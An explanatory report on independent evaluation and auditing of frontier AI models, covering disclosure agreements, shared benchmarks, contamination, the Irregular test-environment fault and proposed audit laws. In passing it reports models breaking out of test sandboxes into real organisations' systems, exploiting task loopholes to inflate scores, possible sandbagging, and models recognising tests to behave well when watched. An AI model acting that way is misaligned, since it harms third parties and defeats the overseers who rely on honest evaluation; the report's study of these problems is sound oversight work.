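Under a more specific agreement with OpenAI, announced on 16 November, Apollo Research will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to its announcement as quoted by thezvi.

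Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for two weeks. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If no logs exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI may decline, in which case Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

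Such a rule makes sense because the engineer may be mistaken, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over information that a company is least likely to have written down. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is therefore important, though readers who learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something may not be able to guess what it was.

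Transluce accepted a tighter limit and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so any fault it finds in such a model may remain unknown outside the two organisations. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some of what it learns.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni the week before. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he too had worked on the incident.

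Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the company did not specify what he had said or when, and it put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both statements appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

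In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email inbox. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately, as Financial Express reports.

In an open letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor. They also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when communicating with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They called the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and said that OpenAI developed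 its internal policies as the work went on, and that Korbak believed he was following those policies.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for breaking "clear policies" on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI's statement did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, who received it, or which rules they had broken. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Korbak or Balesni disclosed anything confidential, whether the rules were as clear at the time as OpenAI says, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone for being equally careless with an ordinary supplier. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more strictly because of whom they were talking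 to.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The dismissals' effect on what the remaining staff tell evaluators is harder to observe.

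## Shared tests and shared testers: when one error reaches every developer

Evaluators and developers often use the same questions, software or testing company. This makes results easier to compare, but an error in any of these affects everyone who relies on it. If all the results came from the same faulty test, readers could be misled even if developers published every outside result in full.

### The case for common tests

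Results from different tests are hard to compare, and so are results from the same test if companies run it differently. OpenAI, for example, reported its scores on 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public test. Anthropic used all 500 from Claude 4 onwards, but sometimes averaged its results over 5 attempts and sometimes over 25. A reader comparing the two companies' scores cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

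A fixed setup avoids this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as a good example. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a person takes to do it. It gives the models it compares the same tasks and scores them the same way. When METR added tasks and moved to new software, it retested models under the new setup so that a change in the measurement would not look like a change in the models.

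Common tests also save work. *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are public institutes. In it, the network expects most evaluators to start by surveying existing public tests. An evaluator with a small staff can then spend its time running a test properly and reading the transcripts.

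When developers all use the same test, they have less room to choose a flattering measure after seeing their scores, though they may still be able to choose favourable settings.

### The case against them

Suppose every developer uses the same test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and all the questions are in English. A model that refuses in English but gives instructions in another language would pass. If five developers' models had this fault, all five would pass.

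Shared tests are also more likely to leak. A test is contaminated when its questions, answers or close variants end up in a model's training data, or when a model with web access finds them during the test. A high score may then reflect memory or a successful search. OpenAI considers this mainly a problem for public and reused tests.

Developers can also train their models until they pass a test, as OpenAI could with the scenarios it obtained from Apollo. Such training may make a model safer, or it may only make the model better at that test.

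A fixed setup can also suit one model better than another. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long task so that the model could still use them. A common harness without this feature would have made GPT-5.5 look less capable than it is. Results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. When the UK AISI raised the limit in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A test that gives every model 10 million tokens may therefore rank them fairly but badly underestimate what an attacker with more money could do.

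### How much a second test adds

Suppose two tests each miss a certain kind of flaw with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, where 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8. The last column of the table assumes that a reader thought the model had a 50% chance of being flawed before the tests, and that neither test raises false alarms.

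| Correlation between the errors | Both tests miss the flaw | Second test catches a flaw that the first missed | Chance the model is flawed after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 17% |

After a single clean result, the reader's estimate would already be 17%. If the two tests always make the same errors, the second clean result should not change that estimate.

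Adding more tests does not solve the problem if they share a blind spot. Suppose that every test gives the same answer for half of all flaws, and the tests err independently for the other half. Then 12% of flaws get past both of two tests, as in the middle row. With five tests, just over 10% get past all five, and no number of tests can bring this below 10%.

A worse test can be more useful as a second check than a better one if its errors are independent of the first test's. If two tests each miss 20% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of flaws get past both. Replacing the second test with an independent one that misses half of all flaws would reduce that to 10%.

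A second evaluator who reruns the first one's test therefore mainly checks the first evaluator's work. She may find that he used the wrong model version, miscounted the failures or left some out, just as the backchecks in Gujarat exposed false readings. But repeating the test, even perfectly, won't reveal a flaw in the model that the test can't detect.

Evaluators who ask different questions can still make correlated errors, because they may use the same model as a grader, or the model being tested may recognise all their tests and behave well in each. The correlations in the example are invented, and evaluators could estimate real ones only by running several tests on models with known flaws. If two tests miss the same planted flaws, using both adds little. Redwood Research supplied models with known flaws for Apollo and OpenAI's study of reward-seeking.

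### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI paid for it, but this became widely known only around 20 December 2024, when the company announced its o3 model and a record score on the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch kept back for checking.

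The mathematicians contracted to write the problems had worked under strict secrecy to prevent leaks. The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that nobody had told them about the funding, and that most of them believed the questions would stay private and only Epoch would run the test. The post's writer believed that even some of the FrontierMath paper's named authors did not know about the funding.

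Epoch AI said it had approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as money. It also said it was free to test any company's model and publish the results. In a reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch added that developers benefit from uncontaminated tests, though this applies less when they want to announce a record than when they want to know how good a model is.

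OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and there is no public evidence that it did, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the holdout set (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch was still developing that set at the time. In an online forum comment, the user bruce objected that Epoch's earlier statements could have led readers to think it already existed (*bruce's Shortform*).

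The 50-problem holdout set can reveal that a model has memorised most of the answers, but it can easily fail to detect a smaller advantage. Suppose a model would normally solve 30% of the problems, and the developer's access to the other 250 raises its score on those to 40%. It would be expected to solve 15 of the 50 unseen problems, but anything from about 9 to 21 would be unsurprising. A result of 20 would be 40%, the same as the inflated score.

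Epoch promised that it would try to tell contributors from the outset who was paying, who would have access to the problems and how they would use them. That addresses the complaint about openness, but it does not make problems that a developer has already seen secret again.

Epoch found a different weakness in 2026, when it audited FrontierMath and corrected errors in 42% of its problems. According to Epoch's summary, reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The faulty problems had held back OpenAI's rivals as well, so the errors had nothing to do with favouritism.

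Shared errors of this kind do limited damage to comparisons between models but can make a threshold useless. Suppose a test marks correct answers as wrong on a fifth of its questions, and a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50%. A model that can solve 60% of the questions will score only 48%, too low to trigger the safeguards. Competitors' scores will be too low by the same proportion, so every company will underestimate its own model even though the ranking looks right.

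### Irregular's faulty test environment

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, runs its hacking tests in simulated computer networks. In September 2025 it raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. In 2026 four developers acknowledged that their models had got into real organisations' systems during tests linked to Irregular.

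Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) followed five days later. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026), and Willison (2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson on the cause. Google's case appears in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A dash means none of these sources gives the detail.

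| Developer | Confirmed publicly | Reported fault | Test scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Internet access that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about | Three scenarios. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real website |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Internet access through a misconfiguration | The fictional target shared its name with a real website |
| Meta | By 6 August | Internet access through a misconfiguration by Irregular | – |
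| Google | 18 September | Improper internet access | In one of three cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real company |

All four developers therefore had the same tester, and in all four cases the models had internet access they should not have had. There is also good evidence that a single fault caused all four cases. OpenAI reported that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". Irregular said that Google's case had the same cause as the others, and according to The Next Web (2026), it described Meta's as exactly the issue Anthropic had disclosed.

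It is less clear how many scenarios were involved. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributed the problem to a single scenario and said that the disclosures after Anthropic's were not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic had described three scenarios, only one of which involved a coincidence of names. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", as quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Most plausibly, one fault in internet access affected several scenarios, and the unlucky choice of name accounts for some of the cases.

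Two other incidents from the same summer do not belong to this group. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. The UK AISI deliberately enabled internet access in its own tests and found unsanctioned activity by models from OpenAI and another developer.

Anthropic's incidents began in April, and Google's happened in May, but nobody noticed the fault until late July. Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led it to search 141,006 old test runs, six of which were part of the incidents. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

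The shared tester then helped to spread the warning. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If the developers had used separate testing companies, the fault might have affected only one of them, but no one would have been as well placed to warn the others. A shared tester offers this advantage only if somebody finds the fault first.

The public had to wait longer. Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and said it had not needed to announce it because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular wrote that it had held back its own account until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but it published the account before Google confirmed its case. The Record noted that Irregular's account gave no total number of incidents. A tester may be more reluctant to publish a full count when four customers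 have separate interests in confidentiality than when only one does.

The fault may also have affected the test results. Models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet could have used it to find tools, or wasted effort on the wrong target. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, which suggests a small effect on average scores. But this figure does not count runs in which a model used the internet harmlessly. Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI did not discuss in these accounts whether any scores needed correcting.

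Anthropic acknowledged that it could have checked the environment's internet connections itself before testing began, instead of relying on a shared understanding that turned out to be wrong. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. It would probably help more if each developer checked separately. A developer that tries to reach the internet from inside the environment can find a tester's mistake that affects every developer, with far less effort than searching 141,006 transcripts.

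### Open test tools

Anyone can download some test tools and run them on any model they can access. One is Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated test conversations. Inspect, from the UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore, are general software for running tests, and both include many public tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such software because it reduces the risk of programming mistakes and makes results easier to repeat.

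Openness also makes errors easier to find. A researcher who distrusts a published result can read the code and run the test again. With a secret test, she depends on the few people who have seen it, and the errors in FrontierMath show how much they can miss. But a bug in popular software can affect every evaluator that uses it, and users who keep a tool's default settings will share its weaknesses. Petri comes from Anthropic, whose earlier auditing agent had worked less well on OpenAI's models than on Claude, so a user who tests other companies' models with Petri should check that a poor result does not come from the tool.

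Releasing a tool such as Petri does less damage to a test than releasing a list of questions, because Petri's conversations differ from run to run and a model cannot simply memorise the answers. But a developer can still run the tool repeatedly during training and keep whichever version of its model does best. Suppose ten versions all misbehave in 5% of conversations, and the developer tests each one in 200 conversations. By chance, the best of the ten will typically show a rate of about 2.6%. The developer could honestly report that figure, even though it is only about half the model's true rate.

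Testing the chosen version on fresh conversations would correct the mistake. The international network similarly advises evaluators tuning their own prompts to find the best settings on one part of a test and keep another part, typically 20–30% of the questions, for the final result. A developer cannot do this properly with a public test if it has already trained on all of it.

The best-documented case of exposure weakening a test is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit of it in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of programming ability. The audit also found that many of the problems the models often failed had faulty scoring, which could reject a correct solution. Exposure can raise scores and faulty scoring can lower them, so the case doesn't show how much either affected the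 results. The evidence is also limited to programming. The effect of exposure is harder to determine for a test of deception, in which a model may learn to recognise the setting without memorising any answer.

### Common reporting rules and varied tests

One compromise is to standardise how evaluators report results while letting the tests differ and keeping some of them secret. Readers would get the information they need to compare results, and developers would not know every question in advance. Both the international network and OpenAI have proposed rules that fit this approach.

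The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about that model's abilities. Like the Canadian guide, the network wants evaluators to record the model's version and settings and report the uncertainty of the result. It also wants them to keep full logs of the test and the grading. It recommends varied questions, so that one peculiarity does not affect them all, and private questions or answers to reduce contamination.

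OpenAI wants each report to begin by stating the kind of claim it supports. An evaluator may be estimating the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards against an attacker, and each purpose requires a different setup. The report should then describe the tasks, the tested system, the budget and the harness, and explain how the evaluator checked for refusals, contamination, broken problems and deliberate underperformance.

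Such details can change what a score means. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting loopholes, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If one evaluator counted such successes and another didn't, a reader might conclude that one of two equally capable models was twice as capable as the other. A common rule to report both figures would prevent this while letting evaluators use different tasks.

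OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators test its models. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, since customers are likely to use the models that way. This is reasonable for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI also suggests Codex's open-source version as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. That suggestion deserves more caution, because other companies' models may do worse in OpenAI's software, just as OpenAI's models made tool errors in Anthropic's. An evaluator could run every model in at least two developers' harnesses and report all the scores.

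Comparing early results with the developer's published scores, as the network advises, can reveal that an evaluator is using a badly configured copy of the model. But if she looks for errors only when her results differ from the developer's, she will tend to miss the errors that make them match. Her final result would then be less independent than it looks. She should examine some of the matching results just as closely.

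The most serious gap is that neither document properly covers tests of how models tend to behave. The network excludes these, along with tests of safeguards and of agents, although it says much of its advice also applies to agents. OpenAI covers agents and safeguards, but says in a footnote that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. Evaluators of scheming therefore get the least help from the two documents, though they probably need common rules more than anyone because their results are so hard to interpret. They could still adopt much of the advice on logs, settings and uncertainty.

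Guidance on reporting failures of the tests themselves has also begun to appear. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations, to restrict network access to an approved list, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. They also define a near miss as an incident that did no harm but easily could have. If Irregular's customers had shared reports of near misses under a common definition, one customer might have noticed the open internet connection before July.

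Keeping part of a test secret still prevents outsiders from finding errors in that part. Evaluators could reduce this problem by letting a second organisation, with no ties to the developer, inspect the secret questions before use, and by publishing old questions once new ones have replaced them. The second organisation should also write some questions itself, because checking the first evaluator's questions may reveal mistakes in them but is less likely to reveal what the test omits.

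## Government testers and laws that require outside audits

A government can make evaluators less dependent on developers by testing models itself or by requiring developers to hire outside auditors. Either way, the developer no longer decides alone who examines it, who pays, what the examiner sees, how the test works and what becomes public. But government testers have so far needed developers' consent to see unreleased models, and the audit laws let the developer choose its auditor.

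### Government institutes as evaluators

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Because both are public bodies, neither has to rely on developers' fees or on donors with a stake in the industry. Brundage and colleagues note that both have found safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI also gives away its testing software.

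However, AISI's access depends on its arrangements with the major developers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, described these as "long-standing arrangements" when he wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Under them, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, although it had given American testers access. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

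### The American block on early access

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro reported this, citing Politico, whose unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended the request by saying that the developers were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

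The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. Asked whether it would last, he said anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

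The block lasted only a few weeks, but it shows that secure funding and skilled staff do not guarantee access. AISI had no power to overrule the White House or Anthropic. The reversal permits American developers to share their models but does not require them to, so AISI still needs each company's agreement. Britain could make testing a legal condition of selling a model there, though a developer might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. The American center has more leverage because most of the leading developers are in its jurisdiction, but it is closer to the White House.

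### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety information, but only Illinois also requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a material chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each developer must hire a third party once a year to audit its compliance.

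The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but it cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would exclude a company like Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and also helps other businesses adopt them. The audit provisions don't require the developer to change auditors after a set number of years, so an auditor could hope that a favorable report would bring next year's contract. In Gujarat, auditors under a similar system reported false readings even though they had to rotate.

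The act handles access better. The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may make them read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditors then report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

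The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with a summary. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The audit provisions entitle the state's attorney general to only a redacted copy, so the office may be unable to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

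Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The larger fine is 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the audit requirement covers, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue.

### The proposed federal law

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, a federal bill with two kinds of audit. The first closely follows the Illinois wording and would check whether a developer keeps to its own framework. It would cover developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million in that time.

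The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers and would have to find each one independent of the AI industry before doing so. Developers could choose among the licensed verifiers.

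A verifier could ask for internal records, systems and interviews with staff, and would have to describe any material limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have the findings softened before the government saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether those fixes were enough. If a state or federal official considered a redaction in the public version too broad, the Under Secretary could read the full report and rule on the redaction.

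A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A developer that obstructed a verifier could be fined $1 million a day. Over a year that would come to $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of the smallest company in this tier.

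The bill was still far from becoming law in December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. They cite a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

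The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that the original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, and names Illinois's SB 315 as a target. Congress could therefore have displaced the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. The reworked version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

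### Voluntary schemes

California has taken a voluntary approach. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets up a framework for verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Together, the laws may make it easier to find a competent auditor, but developers can still choose not to use one.

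The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research. "Adequate" is open to wide interpretation, and a developer might describe even the four days SecureBio had to test Astra as adequate.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins, but they did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor to answer a narrow question in a confidential report.

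The table compares the terms. A dash means that the accounts cited above do not give the term.

| Scheme | Who must be audited | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Redacted report and summary |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary, including staff and systems | Redacted report and summary |
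| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Developer, from a licensed group | Everything reasonably necessary, including staff and systems | Redacted report and summary; government can review redactions |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | – | "Adequate" access and information | – |
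| White House accord | Six signatories | Signatory | – | – |

The binding rules are much better than the voluntary ones on access and publication. They do less about who chooses the auditor, which was central to the problem in Gujarat. Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". None of these schemes appears to include such a rule.

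### Assurance levels and AVERI's pilot

Two auditors may both report that a developer complied with its framework, even if one spent a week reading documents the company picked and the other spent six months with its records and staff. To distinguish such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels and ties an audit's credibility to deep, secure access to non-public information. Illinois has no such levels. It requires auditors to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, but leaves readers to judge how much confidence that justifies.

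AVERI piloted one form of secure access with Google and reported on the pilot on 27 August 2026. The aim was to test a model without showing the questions to Google or the model's weights to AVERI. According to MINT Research, both organisations first approved the code that would run. They then sent the encrypted questions and weights into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. The hardware issued a certificate confirming that the approved code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

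Google also had code that it did not want AVERI to read. The partners let Google hide small pieces of the code but restricted those pieces so that they could not send the questions over the network. But Google's model needed some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the certificate, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

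The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is the cheapest in its family and fits on a single chip. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score. It took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

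The pilot is good evidence that a developer can have its model tested without learning the questions. It provides little evidence about how safe Gemini is. An enclave also helps little with the rest of an audit, because an auditor who wants to know whether a company ignored a warning has to read its records and talk to its staff.

### Would mandatory audits become box-ticking?

An Illinois auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons, all in English. The auditor could confirm that the company asked all 50 and report full compliance, even if the model gives dangerous answers in French. Companies facing a yearly audit may also be tempted to replace precise promises with vague ones that are easier to keep. Illinois requires companies to publish and justify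 material changes to their frameworks, but they can make those changes without anyone's approval.

Even so, somebody should check whether developers keep their promises. OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators largely omit this check, but an Illinois auditor would have to carry it out. For the largest developers, the federal bill also goes beyond compliance, since verifiers would have to consider whether 50 questions in English are enough. It is therefore fair to call an audit box-ticking if it checks only compliance, but much less fair if someone also judges whether the framework is adequate.

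### Is the science too young?

Judging whether a framework is good enough is much harder than checking compliance. Under the federal bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this standard, a verifier would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but evaluators cannot yet tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. A government licence could make the verifier's guess seem more reliable than it is.

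Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, replies that the bill does not fix any testing method in law. It says competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom is not neutral, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the Californian bill. Still, letting verifiers change their methods is better than writing today's tests into a statute.

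Experience in the field is a poor guide to rare disasters, however. If a lenient verifier approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one, and the verifier would look reliable throughout. If a disaster did happen, its victims would probably be unable to sue the verifier, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

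A more promising provision lets the Under Secretary order another assessment at any time to try to reproduce a verifier's findings. At least for capability tests, this could work like the backchecks in Gujarat and expose careless work long before a catastrophe.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave a broader answer to the objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He accepted that it had been right in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required only transparency at the time. Amodei argued that the risks had since become clear, above all when Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI models could threaten computer security on a large scale.

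He now wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, similar to the system used for aviation safety. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

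Amodei's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where the danger has already appeared and a tester can count successful break-ins. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. Test results are also hardest to interpret for loss of control. A law could reasonably require tests in all four areas now, provided that a good result on loss of control does not count as proof of safety.

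Waiting for better science also has a drawback, because laws take so long to take effect. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and developers would then get at least a year from the first suitable licence. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days, the largest developers would not need a verifier until about 18 months after the bill passed.

### Who influences the rules?

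Developers helped to shape the Illinois law. Late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens cannot sue under the act. Amodei counts SB 315 among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. OpenAI has also backed mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

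A company that already employs many safety staff can meet such rules more easily than a smaller rival, and may prefer a mild law now to a stricter one after an accident. But the same amendments also addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI. Developers also know better than most legislators what an auditor would need to see. Their influence on a law is more worrying when it weakens a duty than when it clarifies one. Amodei's own proposal would let the government stop Anthropic from releasing a model, which is a real concession even if it would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

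Would-be auditors also have an interest in these laws. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, and a law that requires companies to buy audits creates work for organisations like it. As a sensible precaution, the FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report each year on whether the verifiers are really independent of the AI industry.

### Governments have interests of their own

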